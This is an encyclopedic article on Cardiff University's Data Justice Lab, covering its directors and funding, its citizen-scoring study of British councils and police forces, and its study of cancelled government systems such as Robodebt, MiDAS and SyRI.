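# The Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University: founders, directors and research on datafication

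## The lab, its founders and its directors since 2017

The Data Justice Lab is a research group at Cardiff University's School of Journalism, Media and Culture. Its members study how governments and companies affect people, particularly those already at a disadvantage, by collecting data about them and acting on it. Three media scholars at the school, Lina Dencik, Arne Hintz and Joanna Redden, launched the lab in March 2017. Emiliano Treré later became a fourth director, and the four now hold posts at universities in Britain, Canada and Spain. The lab's two main empirical studies concern public services. The first, from 2018, traced how British public bodies score citizens, and the second, from 2022, examined why governments had abandoned automated systems.

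The lab studies datafication, which turns social activity and behaviour into data that someone can collect, analyse and act on. For example, a missed school day is recorded in a database, and a program may then treat that record as a sign of a family in trouble. Dencik explained in a 2025 interview, Goldsmiths' *€2.5 million project examines use of AI and platform providers*, that the aim is usually to make a prediction or a recommendation.

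The lab's approach is data justice, which means judging uses of data by their effects on social justice, and not only by privacy, accuracy or bias. Redden's 2025 handbook chapter, *Data justice*, describes investigations of systems in policing and child welfare. They found that some of the most heavily weighted variables, such as a person's postcode or whether they receive benefits, were proxies for ethnicity or poverty. An agency could keep such a system's records secure and its calculations correct, and still keep sending officials to the same poor neighbourhoods.

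### From the Snowden leaks to the launch

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents on the digital surveillance programmes of several Western democracies. Within a few years, two of the lab's founders were studying the consequences. Hintz had a grant from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), Britain's public funder of social science, for "Digital Citizenship and Surveillance Society", a project on how the leaks had changed relations between the British state, the media and citizens. Dencik also worked on that project and ran another, "Managing Threats", on how British police used social media to watch for domestic extremism and disorder.

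Redden approached the subject by studying government. She had been a reporter and written a book on how news coverage shapes the politics of poverty. At the Infoscape lab in Toronto, she contributed to a project on social media and big data, and in 2015 she published a chapter on how big data was affecting Canadian governance.

Dencik, Hintz and Jonathan Cable used the phrase "data justice" before the lab existed, in the title of a 2016 paper on political activists and resistance to surveillance. They hoped that treating data as a matter of social justice would draw in a wider political movement than privacy had. Cardiff University also lists four events from 2015 and 2016 as forerunners of the lab, two in Cardiff and the others at academic conferences in Fukuoka and Leicester.

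Cardiff University announced the lab's opening on 20 March 2017 in *Data Justice Lab launched* (2017), with the three founders as co-directors. The keynote speakers were all from outside British academia: Virginia Eubanks of the think tank New America, Malavika Jayaram of the Digital Asia Hub and Steven Renderos of the Center for Media Justice, an American campaign group. Dencik now dates the founding to 2016, which may be when the planning began.

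### Four directors, four universities

Biographies of the directors go out of date quickly, and the old ones stay online. A copy of Dencik's former staff page, Cardiff University's *Professor Lina Dencik*, still lists her as in post there. Current pages can also be inconsistent. Western University's *Joanna Redden* gives her rank as Professor in the heading but Associate Professor in the text below. The dates in this section come from university pages and the directors' own publications, and some are only ranges.

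Redden was the first to leave, moving in July 2020 to the Faculty of Information and Media Studies at Western University in London, Ontario. When the faculty introduced its new staff that year, it said she would continue to co-direct the lab and turn its work towards Canada. She is now also one of four co-directors of the Starling Centre, the faculty's first research centre, which studies the effects of digital technologies on communities. In March 2026 she won one of eight Dorothy Killam Fellowships, worth $80,000 a year for two years. According to Western University's *Joanna Redden awarded Dorothy Killam Fellowship for AI research* (2026), she plans to focus on accountability and public participation in decisions about AI in Canada, where the federal government has documented more than 400 AI applications of its own.

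It is less clear when Treré became a director. He had taught in Mexico and held research fellowships in Canada and Italy before he came to Cardiff as a lecturer in 2017, the year the lab launched, and he was not one of its founders. In the author notes to a May 2019 article, Dencik, Hintz and colleagues listed the three founders as co-directors and Treré as "a member". In *Agendas datificadas* (2021), an interviewer for an academic journal introduced him as a co-director. He probably became the fourth director between those two dates, but no university page gives the year.

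He next went to Spain, first to the University of Valencia as a distinguished professor and then to the University of Santiago de Compostela. The start date of the Santiago post is missing from the university pages as well. He was there by September 2026, when CiTIUS, the university's computing centre, advertised his talk in *«Ao Sol» (session XVI)*. He has kept a post at Cardiff throughout as Reader, the British rank just below professor.

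Dencik spent longer at Cardiff than Redden or Treré did before moving abroad. She arrived as a lecturer in 2012, after working as a television producer and then at the Central European University in Budapest, and became a professor in 2020. She later moved to Goldsmiths, University of London, where she had taken her doctorate. Neither university gives a date for the move, but she had moved by 17 February 2025, when she published *‘Rescuing’ data justice?* (2025) with Goldsmiths as her affiliation. Her current Goldsmiths staff page, *Lina Dencik*, lists her as University Research Leader in AI Justice and as co-founder and director of the lab.

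Hintz is the only founder still at Cardiff. He was a senior lecturer there in 2019. By June 2026 he was a Reader and Director of Postgraduate Research, and the only member of academic staff listed on Cardiff's page about the lab.

The lab has become a network as a result. *Data Justice Lab*, a June 2026 entry in Mapping the Arts and Humanities, Britain's register of humanities research facilities, lists Cardiff as the home university, Goldsmiths as a partner, and Western and Santiago as further partnerships. It also lists the Starling Centre and DATACTIVE, a research group on data activism. Each director wins grants and hires staff through their own university, and the conferences bring people back to Cardiff.

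### Money and projects

Outside funders have paid for the lab's work project by project, and most have not published the amounts. The lab's largest grant in its Cardiff years came from the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's fund for basic research. It paid for DATAJUSTICE, which Dencik led from 2018 to the end of 2023. The EU covered the project's full cost of €1,383,920, according to *Data Justice*, a page by Opendata, web and dolomites that republishes EU grant data.

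DATAJUSTICE was a set of case studies in three areas: migration, policing and work. On migration, the researchers looked at fingerprinting, mobile phones and cash cards in the asylum process in Britain and Greece. On policing, they studied risk assessment tools and recognition technologies, including software that identifies speakers by voice, in the Netherlands, Belgium and Britain. On work, they studied automated hiring and the management of call centre and postal workers by algorithm, in Greece, the Netherlands and Britain. They also carried out technical analysis of the main systems and studied how EU digital policy treated social rights.

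In *Data Justice*, the closing report on CORDIS (the EU's database of research results), the team concluded that marginalised groups often experience these systems as particularly harmful, and that the harm was hard to separate from the institution using the system and from its history. They also found that people debating justice and data mostly discussed individual rights, such as privacy and free expression, and neglected collective and economic rights. These are the grant-holder's own conclusions, and the short report doesn't give the number of interviews or sites, so it is better evidence of what kinds of harm exist than of how common they are.

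The Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network that George Soros founded, have been the lab's other regular backer. They paid for the 2018 scoring study and a two-year project, co-led by Treré, on how citizens might take part in auditing such systems. Canada's International Development Research Centre, through its India office, funded a project on data policies. Carnegie UK, a charitable trust, supported the 2022 study of cancelled systems. Redden's funders also include the Nuffield Foundation and Canada's research council for the social sciences, according to the Rotman Institute of Philosophy's *Joanna Redden*.

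The current projects belong to individual directors, and their subject has shifted from particular systems towards the companies and the infrastructure behind them:

- **AIDEMOCRACY** is an international study, with Dencik as lead investigator, of how large technology companies influence government, policy, the media and civil society. As Dencik, in *Postdoc position on AIDEMOCRACY*, told applicants, the teams use interviews and discourse analysis and concentrate on data centres, intellectual property and automation. The ESRC funds it through a transatlantic scheme.
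- **STATETECH**, also Dencik's, has €2.5 million from the ERC. It covers public bodies' use of AI across European welfare states, from software that predicts benefit fraud to safeguarding apps in schools. Dencik wants to test the idea of a "tenant-state", a government that rents its basic systems from technology firms and cannot easily leave.
- **DataECO** is Treré's project at Santiago, on the environmental costs of digital infrastructure and on the activists who oppose data centres or use data in environmental campaigns.

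The lab has held four conferences. More than 200 people came to the first, in May 2018, among them computer scientists, lawyers, geographers and campaigners. The second, in 2021, was about public participation. For the third, in June 2023, the organisers asked for work on groups and communities, complaining in the Data Justice Lab's *Collective Experiences in the Datafied Society* (2023) that discussion of datafication too often centred on individuals. About 200 scholars attended the fourth, "The Datafied State", on 1 and 2 June 2026. In Cardiff University's *Leading critical data and AI scholars gather in Cardiff* (2026), Hintz acknowledged that AI "can be an effective tool" but said the closeness of governments and technology companies now needed examining.

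### What the lab means by data justice

The four directors set out their idea in *Exploring Data Justice* (2019), the introduction to a journal issue of papers from the first conference, and at greater length in their book *Data Justice* (2022). They objected that the existing debate set efficiency and security against privacy and data protection, and that both sides treated data as a technical object that could be good or bad in itself. The directors wanted to ask who generates data, for what purpose, and who benefits when someone acts on it. They also thought the discussion focused too much on the United States, and that Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America would raise different problems and need different answers.

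They wrote that their own phrase, "data justice", can look like an oxymoron because data is so central to modern capitalism, and that making it a goal might lend respectability to structures that ought to be overturned first. They therefore preferred to use it as a form of critique that starts from existing struggles against inequality. They acknowledged that others keep it as an ideal because it helps people argue for particular reforms. Redden follows their preference in summarising the book, saying that data justice has no predefined end goal and no fixed set of practices.

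Linnet Taylor, whose account of data justice appeared in 2017, is closer to the second. The directors group Taylor with scholars who respond to inequality by drawing up new principles for governing data. Redden says Taylor's framework takes account of oppression and of differences between societies, and stresses autonomy, including the ability to opt out of data collection. An auditor could use that last principle to check whether people can really refuse a particular system. The lab's version supplies no such test, and two people could apply it to the same database and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. Its advantage is in cases where people have a right to refuse but can't realistically use it. Someone who needs benefits to pay the rent, for example, can't realistically opt out of the benefit office's records, so it is more useful to ask why the office wants the data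 and how the data affects the people in it. The two approaches are compatible enough that Taylor and Dencik wrote a paper together in 2020 on the limits of data ethics.

A more serious objection, made by Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Jędrzej Niklas in the same 2019 journal issue, is that the lab has put the emphasis in the wrong place. They interviewed European human rights organisations and found that many "see through" technology to older kinds of injustice such as discrimination. If the underlying problem is racist policing, calling it a data problem can invite a larger dataset or a corrected algorithm while the policing continues. Gangadharan and Niklas wanted researchers to "decentre" technology and start with the people who have a history of fighting the injustice.

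Dencik accepts most of this and argues in her 2025 article that something like it has already happened. Companies wrote ethics codes, regulators asked for risk assessments, and campaigners demanded data rights. Nearly all of them treated harm as something that happens to individuals and looked for remedies that left the market in place. Talk of data justice could even help to legitimise the systems it was meant to challenge.

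She replies by keeping the term and tying it to collective action. She borrows from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who tried to rescue justice from liberal theories that confined it to fair procedures in public institutions, and from feminist writers who ask which social structures limit people's choices. She also takes up the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen's argument that data about one person is always used to act on others like them, so the interests at stake belong to whole populations and call for democratic control. Her best practical evidence comes from research she cites, which found that workplaces with works councils or a legal right of co-determination, as in Germany and Sweden, cope better with intrusive data systems than those without.

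That is a good answer for employees, who have unions and sometimes a say guaranteed by law, but a weaker one for people whom a police force or benefit office has scored. The closest equivalent to a works council for them in Dencik's article is the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles campaign group that has to press its case from outside and has none of a council's legal powers.

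## Citizen scoring in British councils and police forces

In 2018 nobody had a full list of the British public bodies that scored people, so the lab's researchers wrote to hundreds of public bodies to ask whether they did. The report *Data Scores as Governance* (Dencik, Hintz and colleagues, 2018) presents the results and six case studies. The journal article *The ‘golden view’* (Dencik, Redden and colleagues, 2019) builds on them. Its title comes from a manager at Camden Council in London and refers to the picture of residents that a council gets by combining its departments' records.

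The researchers defined "citizen scoring" as government use of data analytics to categorise, assess and predict the behaviour of individuals or populations. The systems they found under this wide definition have little in common. One ranks offenders by how dangerous they are, while another mostly works out whether two records belong to the same person.

The researchers sent 423 Freedom of Information requests to councils and partner agencies, 20 about particular systems and 403 in general terms. Between May and November 2018 they also interviewed 27 people, 17 who worked in the public sector on the systems in the case studies and 10 from civil society groups such as Liberty, Big Brother Watch, Disabled People Against the Cuts and the British Association of Social Workers. The article also draws on two London workshops for officials, campaigners and academics. The researchers chose the campaigners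 for their familiarity with affected communities, and did not set out to interview people about their own scores.

### Testing the figure of 53 councils

By the time the researchers wrote the article, they had received answers to 328 of their 423 requests. According to the report's totals from October 2018, 173 bodies said they had no such systems, 59 said they held no information, and 96 supplied anything from one line naming a common program to a full set of documents. Of the 85 general requests that succeeded, ten produced a contract and only three produced an impact assessment.

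In a review, *Data scores as governance* (2019), Maranke Wieringa of Utrecht University called the report and its online database of documents very valuable, but complained that the researchers had merged different kinds of empty answer, which makes the method hard to judge. This is only partly fair, because the report separates "no systems" from "no information" in its totals and merges them only in its discussion of individual questions. The researchers themselves raised a bigger problem, which is that a council that said no may not have recognised the term "data analytics".

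Dencik and colleagues used the answers to identify 53 councils that were using predictive analytics, and published the list. The list is very mixed. Bournemouth has seven entries, including two programs that control traffic lights and one that models roundabouts. Copeland is listed only for mapping software, and Birmingham for two general reporting packages. Kent is also listed, although the county council had told the lab that spring that it had not yet deployed predictive analytics. The article warns that not all predictive analytics leads to citizen scoring, but the number 53 is misleading on its own.

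The 19 councils with Risk Based Verification are the largest group that clearly scores people. This software gives each claim for housing benefit or council tax support a score for risk of fraud or error, which determines how closely staff check the claim. Two people applying for the same benefit may have to supply different amounts of evidence. Companies such as Xantura and the credit reference agency CallCredit sell the software. Officials often refused to describe anti-fraud systems, saying the details would help fraudsters.

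Bristol, Hackney, Tower Hamlets and Newham had systems for profiling children or families, which brings the total to 23. A few other entries probably belong with them, such as Northamptonshire's scale for predicting whether young offenders will be convicted again. So around half the list is citizen scoring in the ordinary sense. The list also omits Camden, one of the lab's own case studies, and public bodies had blocked, delayed or not yet answered the remaining 95 requests. The figure for the whole list therefore overstates how many councils are known to score people, and it can't show how many actually did.

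The article's list of 14 police forces comes from the human rights group Liberty, which had sent 90 requests of its own. Most of these forces used software that maps areas where crime is likely, and two were still developing it. Only three forces (Avon and Somerset, Durham, and West Midlands) assessed individuals.

### How Bristol scored children

Bristol's Think Family database grew out of Troubled Families, a national programme launched in 2011 for families with problems such as unemployment, crime and truancy. Council staff built the system themselves, partly because they wanted to be able to explain it. By 2018 it covered about 54,000 families and had 35 sets of data, including school attendance, criminal records, domestic abuse and mental health problems. The first use was simply to show a social worker what other agencies knew about a family. The team then built a model on top of it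 to find children at risk of sexual exploitation, which worked like this:

1. The team profiled a group of children whom the authorities had confirmed as victims over the previous two or three years. Barnardo's, a children's charity, helped to gather the evidence.
2. The software compared every young person in the database with that group and gave each a score from 0 to 100 for how closely they matched.
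3. Staff with access saw the score next to a paragraph giving the reasons for it. The designers avoided traffic-light colours and the label "high risk", so that nobody would treat the number as a verdict.
4. If the child already had a case coordinator, the coordinator received an alert and a request to record what they were doing to keep the child safe. If nobody was working with the family, the team encouraged a colleague to make contact.

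A manager told Dencik and colleagues that the score meant only that a child had the same characteristics as someone who had been exploited, and was not a prediction. This is a fair description of the statistics, but the distinction makes little difference to the family because the council acts on the score either way. In one year, the council used the model to find the highest scores and then allocated 243 cases to key workers.

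The model counted only things that raise risk. A girl who had stopped going to school would get the same score whether or not she had a devoted grandmother and a football team. The developers knew this and relied on the case worker to consider what the model left out. They also worried about feedback loops. If a high score leads someone to alert the police, and contact with the police raises the score, the score can keep rising even though the child has done nothing new.

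Every week the system checked its own precision (the share of flagged children who belonged to the group the model was meant to identify) and recall (the share of that group it flagged). The software warned the team if accuracy fell below a threshold. But the council hadn't consulted the families, or studied whether early help based on the scores did any good.

### How Avon and Somerset Police ranked offenders

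Avon and Somerset Police adopted Qlik Sense, a commercial data analysis program, while facing cuts of about £80 million. Managers first used it to track staff performance. By 2018 the force had about 4,000 licences and ran more than 30 applications on the program, one of which scored around 250,000 offenders.

Each offender's score, again from 0 to 100, gave the likelihood of offending. The force combined it with a harm rating, so that someone with a record of rape or attempted murder ranked above a shoplifter who was equally likely to reoffend. An escalation measure moved people up the list if their behaviour had worsened in the past week, or even overnight. A similar model scored people's risk of becoming victims, using records such as earlier crimes against them and times they had gone missing. A coordinator said this model was less accurate.

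Officers used the scores to help decide whom to manage. A specialist team supervised the offenders whom officers had graded red, and neighbourhood officers supervised those graded amber. When an offender improved and moved out of red, the team looked among the high scorers for a possible replacement. The force also identified the 15 people it thought most likely to commit serious domestic abuse and brought in other agencies.

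An inspector said this fitted the unit's work badly at first. Her officers knew that events such as a break-up could push a person back into crime, but they learned of them through intelligence reports, which Qlik Sense didn't take in. She said the software became much more effective once they accepted it as one tool among others. The coordinator described another weakness, which was that a person could score high because of a link to a murder inquiry that had cleared them.

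### Matching and planning without predicting

Camden's Resident Index also produces scores, but these measure how likely it is that two records describe the same person. The council has 16 separate systems, including those for housing, schools, libraries and parking, and a person's name may be spelled differently across them. IBM software compares the records, and a different date of birth lowers the score. Staff can then see everyone associated with an address, which helps them find people who illegally sublet council flats or use a false address to claim a school place. A wrong match could still harm someone by sending investigators to the wrong home. Camden also used the data to spare some disabled residents from reapplying for parking badges when nothing had changed.

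Kent's Integrated Dataset covers almost two million people, and its main users are the county's public health analysts. The data is pseudonymised, with a code derived from each person's NHS number replacing their name, so analysts can follow a patient from family doctor to hospital without knowing who the patient is. They see an age instead of a date of birth, and an area of about 1,500 residents instead of a postcode. They have used the data to find groups who miss health checks and to test whether home visits by the fire service improved people's health. The first evaluation of the visits found no significant effect.

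In Manchester, caseworkers can use a database that mainly shows facts about named families, including their connections to other people. Analysts work separately with anonymised extracts to try to predict, for example, when a child will officially become "in need". The council generally asks people for consent to share their data. Hackney, which used Xantura's software to alert caseworkers to families, did not ask for consent because officials thought it would make the system less effective.

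These systems vary so much that an objection to one may not apply to another. Stigma is a reasonable worry about a child's exploitation score, but it's hard to see how coded health records could stigmatise a Kent resident. The worries in Kent are hacking and re-identification, both of which councillors there raised.

### The argument over scoring

Officials usually gave funding cuts as their first reason for using these systems. Central government had cut its funding of English councils by up to 60% since 2010. In a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), the London borough of Barking and Dagenham gave a lower figure, 27% in real terms, for the fall in core spending power, which also counts council tax. The borough presented its joined-up database as a way to reach people before their problems grew. Officials also pointed to children such as Victoria Climbié and Baby P, who died after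 agencies failed to share or act on what they knew. A former Camden employee thought that caution about sharing data had gone on "far too long".

They answered most criticism by saying that a professional always has the final say. A manager in Bristol said it was "not computer says yes or no". But the people nearest the systems were less comfortable with this. A data scientist in Bristol feared that workers would see a number on a screen and forget their own knowledge. The police inspector was concerned about blame. Officers might think person B is more dangerous than person A, although A has the higher score, and work with B. If A then kills someone, the officers will have to defend that choice. Officers who follow the ranking are less likely to have to defend themselves, so a formal right to overrule the computer can be hard to use.

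The civil society groups objected to labelling people at all. An Open Rights Group interviewee asked what right a council had to class a poor family as a risk. Netpol, which monitors the police, said that most people never encounter such systems because they cover only groups the authorities already consider risky. Critics also argued that variables such as time on benefits are proxies for poverty. Dencik and colleagues supported this mainly with research from other countries and had not tested whether it was true of the British models. Later reporting has strengthened the argument. According to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects*, Bristol's exploitation models used data on rent arrears and free school meals.

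The researchers' own, broader complaint was that a score can rise with a child's absences from school but doesn't account for cuts to the school's budget, so it directs attention to the family and away from the causes. This is true, but a social worker who can help one family this week can't do much about school funding. The complaint is a better argument against governments that offer data systems in place of services than against a council trying to ration the services it has left.

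The critics' strongest objection is to the secrecy. People in the six case studies had no way to learn their score, find out how the software had produced it, or challenge it. The officials didn't dispute this. The man detectives had cleared of murder would have to rely on an officer noticing the mistake.

Neither the researchers nor the organisations they studied could show how the scores affected people. Interviewees often couldn't say how a system had led to any concrete action, and councils said they lacked the money for a full evaluation. The closest thing to a measured benefit was Camden's own estimate that it had saved £800,000 by finding illegal sublets. Manchester had an estimate of staff time saved, but the lab couldn't check this figure because it failed to get an interview with frontline workers. The researchers did not trace anyone whom a score had wrongly flagged, so the harms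 were also unmeasured.

Wieringa's other main criticism was that the report paid little attention to the people who used the scores at work. This is too harsh on the police case study, which includes an inspector, but it fits the Bristol one, which quotes only a manager and a data scientist. Reviewers who spoke to Bristol's frontline staff five years later heard a very different account.

### Bristol and Avon and Somerset since 2018

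Bristol added a second model, for criminal exploitation, in 2019 and stopped using both in 2023. The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn’t safeguarding* (2026) dates the closure to May 2023 and quotes the council's conclusion that the models were "not fit for operational use".

For their 2026 Liberty Investigates and WIRED investigation, *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, Wilding and Burgess obtained the independent review that the council had commissioned from Social Finance, a non-profit. The reviewers thought the database was useful and could bring quicker responses, but called the risk scores its "weakest element". Staff told the reviewers that girls they knew to be exploited did not appear in the results, and one had noticed that recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than burglars. The reviewers wanted to test the models but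 couldn't find the source code, although the council had built its own system so that it could explain it.

The decline happened because the police wanted to score children across their whole area, which includes five councils, but could not get the other councils to share their data. They therefore dropped Bristol's data as well and relied on police records, which left out many of the social factors in the original model. The council had kept a failing model in use, but the scores seem to have got worse when the model had less personal information, contrary to what a privacy campaigner might hope.

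Gary Davies, the former police officer who led the project, says the scores did little harm because staff neither understood nor valued them, and that they already knew most of what the model produced. He also believes the wider project helped to protect children. But if staff ignored the scores, it is hard to explain why the council said it had allocated 243 cases with the model's help. Debbie Watson, a University of Bristol professor who has studied the project since 2022, believes the scores seriously affected some young people. Neither the council nor the police appears to have kept records of why they stopped using the scores, so nobody can now settle this disagreement.

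The database is still running and holds records on about 475,000 current and former residents. Schools can consult it through an app. Bristol also still scores pupils for the risk that they will end up without a job, training or a place in education. The council says analytics has never replaced professional judgement. The council and the police credited the app with helping to protect hundreds of children, according to The Bristol Cable's *Police and council defend safeguarding app after calls to stop collecting info*.

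Families still have difficulty finding out what the system holds about them. The Bristol Cable reported that after a 14-year-old boy was assaulted, police referred him to social services as a possible gang recruit. When his mother asked for his data, the council wanted him to send his own consent from his school email account. She eventually received some papers about the incident, but nothing showing how he appeared in the databases. No evidence shows that a score played any part in the referral, and she has no easy way to find out whether one did.

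Avon and Somerset Police have continued to use predictive models. The force gave Wilding and Burgess performance data on 13 models from 2017 to 2024, and they passed it to Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms. Eticas found that most of the models had low precision. A model meant to identify likely burglars had a precision of under 10% for more than three years, though the force says it never deployed that model.

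The model behind the Offender Management App, which is in use, flags only about one in three of the people who will offend. About three in four of those it flags do offend. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because officers watch the people flagged and so are more likely to record their offences.

On its web page *Data science*, Avon and Somerset Police denies that any of its models assess how likely an individual is to commit a crime, and describes the output as "a risk score to aid professional judgement". But in 2018 its own staff had described the score as the likelihood of offending. The force also says on the page that an ethics group reviews every project, but a spokesperson told Wilding and Burgess that the group had never met, because no model had raised a potential ethical issue.

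John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol, may bring the first court case about the app. In 2024 he asked how the force was using his data. The force at first refused to say, but after he hired solicitors it confirmed that he was on the app. A year later it told him he had no score, because nothing had linked him to an offence in the previous two years. In July 2025 his lawyers gave notice of a legal challenge, supported by Liberty, the parent organisation of Liberty Investigates. The force now says it is looking for an independent party to review its models.

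## Why governments stopped using automated decision systems

Before Bristol gave up its exploitation scores, Redden had led a search for abandoned automated decision systems (ADS) in Britain and other countries. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) listed 61 that public bodies had paused or cancelled. They defined an ADS as a technical system designed to help or replace human decision making. They thought the cancellations would show the limits of such systems and wanted officials to learn from the cancellations when planning new ones.

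### Counting the cancellations

The search covered Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States, Britain and other parts of Europe whose languages the team could read. Between February and September 2020, the researchers asked academics and campaigners for examples and searched news reports and official documents by keyword. They found 33 systems in North America, 10 in Britain, 11 elsewhere in Europe, and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 32 were in policing and law, 12 in welfare and fraud detection, and 5 in child protection.

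Governments had put 31 of the systems into use before stopping them. They dropped nine after a pilot and three during development. The remaining 18 were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. The researchers also recorded why each system stopped, often giving several reasons for the same one:

| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
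| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

The cancellation rate is unknown because nobody knows how many systems governments were running. The 12 welfare systems could be most of those in use or a tiny share. The search also favoured cases that had made the news. It would probably miss a council that let a software licence lapse without publicity, so the list exaggerates how often journalists and campaigners play a part. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that the list may be incomplete and that the influence of media coverage is hard to prove.

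Facial recognition raises the total further because each city's ban counts separately, although the cities were reacting to the same technology and often to the same research. It accounts for 17 of the 32 cases in policing and law, and 13 American cities had banned it. Nine of the 19 "legal actions" were votes by city councils to ban facial recognition or predictive policing. The other ten were court challenges, of which eight succeeded.

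"Cancelled" is also a loose term. Spokane, in Washington state, replaced its own tool for assessing defendants before trial with an off-the-shelf one. Some British councils gave up Risk Based Verification partly because a national benefit reform had left them with fewer claims to check.

The researchers chose 12 cases to study closely, four each in fraud detection, policing and child welfare. They hoped to interview two or three people about each case, but interviewed only 23 in all, and officials often refused. All three interviewees in the Dutch case, for example, had worked on the campaign or lawsuit against the system. The case studies therefore give a better account of how people fought the systems than of how managers saw them.

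### Hackney's list of families

Hackney Council in London began using Xantura's Early Help Profiling System in 2015. The software combined records on school attendance, health, housing and family finances to produce a risk score, and alerted a social worker if a family's score crossed a threshold. After two years of testing, the council began receiving a list of 10 to 20 families each month. London Councils, which represents the capital's local authorities, had introduced the trial partly because it hoped earlier help would save money.

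By 2018 the alerts had reportedly led to early support for 400 families and reduced the time staff spent looking for information. A year later the council ended the pilot. A spokesperson said the data was more limited than expected and its quality varied, so the results weren't useful enough to justify spending more.

Both accounts can be true. The software could have sent 400 families to a caseworker without finding any whom a teacher or doctor would have missed. To know whether it helped, the council would have needed to compare these families with similar ones the software hadn't flagged, and Redden and colleagues found no such comparison. They also list no interviews for this case. The council's explanation is plausible, but there had also been public criticism over privacy, and it is impossible to tell how much that mattered.

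### How Robodebt invented debts

Australia's Online Compliance Intervention, which critics called Robodebt, was meant to recover overpaid benefits. An older system had compared what claimants reported with tax office records, and officials investigated any mismatch. In 2016 the government let the software send debt notices without an official investigating first. The number of notices rose from 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

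The software divided a person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights. Redden and colleagues mistakenly say it estimated annual income from a fortnight's income, but they also quote a government statement that refers to averaging tax office data.

An example with invented figures shows how it could go wrong. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other half. While unemployed, she claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200. She correctly reports no earnings and receives the full amount for 13 fortnights.

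Her income for the year is $26,000, which the software averages to $1,000 a fortnight. On that income she would have been entitled to only $100 a fortnight. The software therefore calculates that each of her 13 payments was $400 too high and bills her for $5,200, although she owes nothing.

Averaging works for someone whose pay never changes but fails for people with casual, seasonal or short-term work, who are also likely to move on and off benefits. They had 21 days to correct the record, and some had to look for paperwork from seven years earlier. Others learned of the debt from a debt collector because the letter had gone to an old address.

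The Commonwealth Ombudsman and a Senate committee examined the scheme in 2017, but it continued for more than two years. In November 2019, in a case brought by Victoria Legal Aid, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It later admitted that almost 400,000 people had paid $721 million they didn't owe, and agreed to return it. It also settled a class action for $1.2 billion, according to Redden and colleagues.

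A Royal Commission later uncovered information that was not considered in the first settlement, and the claimants' lawyers successfully appealed. On 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further $548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share $475 million of it, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion and reports that some victims went without food or died by suicide.

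In September 2026 parliament passed a law exempting the payments from various financial rules (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The payments will not count as taxable income or reduce other benefits, and are due before the end of the year, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The company that funded the lawsuit is still disputing its payout, and Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reported its appeal in August.

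### MiDAS and other fraud systems

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment insurance. From October 2013, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared claims with employers' records. Claimants reported their work every week, but employers' data arrived every quarter, so the software averaged it across the weeks. Someone who worked 20 hours one week and none the next could appear to have given false information for both weeks.

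MiDAS treated such a mismatch as possible fraud. It sent a notice to the claimant's mailbox with the agency, which many people had no reason to check, and gave them ten days to answer. If they didn't, the system billed them for the amount plus a penalty of four times as much. No other state charged a penalty of more than 150%. After a 30-day appeal period, the state could take the money from their wages or tax refunds.

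According to Redden and colleagues, Michigan's Auditor General found that 40,000 fraud cases were false, that the system was wrong 93% of the time, and that the agency ignored 96% of callers. People lost their homes or went bankrupt. The agency's penalty account grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $68.8 million in September 2014, so the agency had little financial reason to look for errors.

The agency stopped the automatic findings in September 2015, five months after claimants filed a federal lawsuit. It apologised in 2017, and that year the state legislature passed a law requiring people to do the fraud assessments. MiDAS itself remained in use. In March 2020 the head of a legal clinic told state senators that the agency was probably still pursuing close to 20,000 of the people it had charged.

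The damage done by Robodebt and MiDAS came mainly from a faulty average and a decision to make claimants disprove the result. Neither error required sophisticated technology. Joel Townsend of Victoria Legal Aid told the researchers that in Australia "the failure was upstream of the technology".

The Dutch System Risk Indication, or SyRI, ended after a court ruled against the law behind it. SyRI linked government records on matters such as work, property and debts, and flagged addresses where it calculated a higher risk of benefit or tax fraud. A trade union held meetings in two Rotterdam neighbourhoods where the authorities were using it, and the mayor stopped the local project. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life, and criticised the lack of transparency, which prevented people from checking or challenging the system. The minister responsible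 decided not to appeal, saying that SyRI hadn't been effective.

### A police experiment in Germany

Between 2015 and 2019, the German state of Baden-Württemberg had police in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe test whether PRECOBS, its burglary prediction software, worked. PRECOBS relies on "near repeats", the tendency of professional burglars to return soon to the area of a recent break-in.

Three times a day, the police loaded new burglary reports into the program. It compared details such as the method of entry, the stolen goods and the location with patterns from earlier years. If a burglary fitted the pattern and had happened in an area with a history of repeat burglaries, the software proposed an alert. An operator checked the alert before sending the local station a map and the best times to patrol. Each alert lasted seven days.

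The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law evaluated both phases of the pilot. The software was moderately effective in urban areas but not in rural ones, and it didn't capture many kinds of burglary. About half the officers supported it and half opposed it. Analysts liked the clear overview of recent crimes, while others complained that the alerts tied up officers needed elsewhere. The trial cost about €500,000. The police concluded that the money would be better spent on other work, and the state's interior minister, Thomas Strobl, ended the project.

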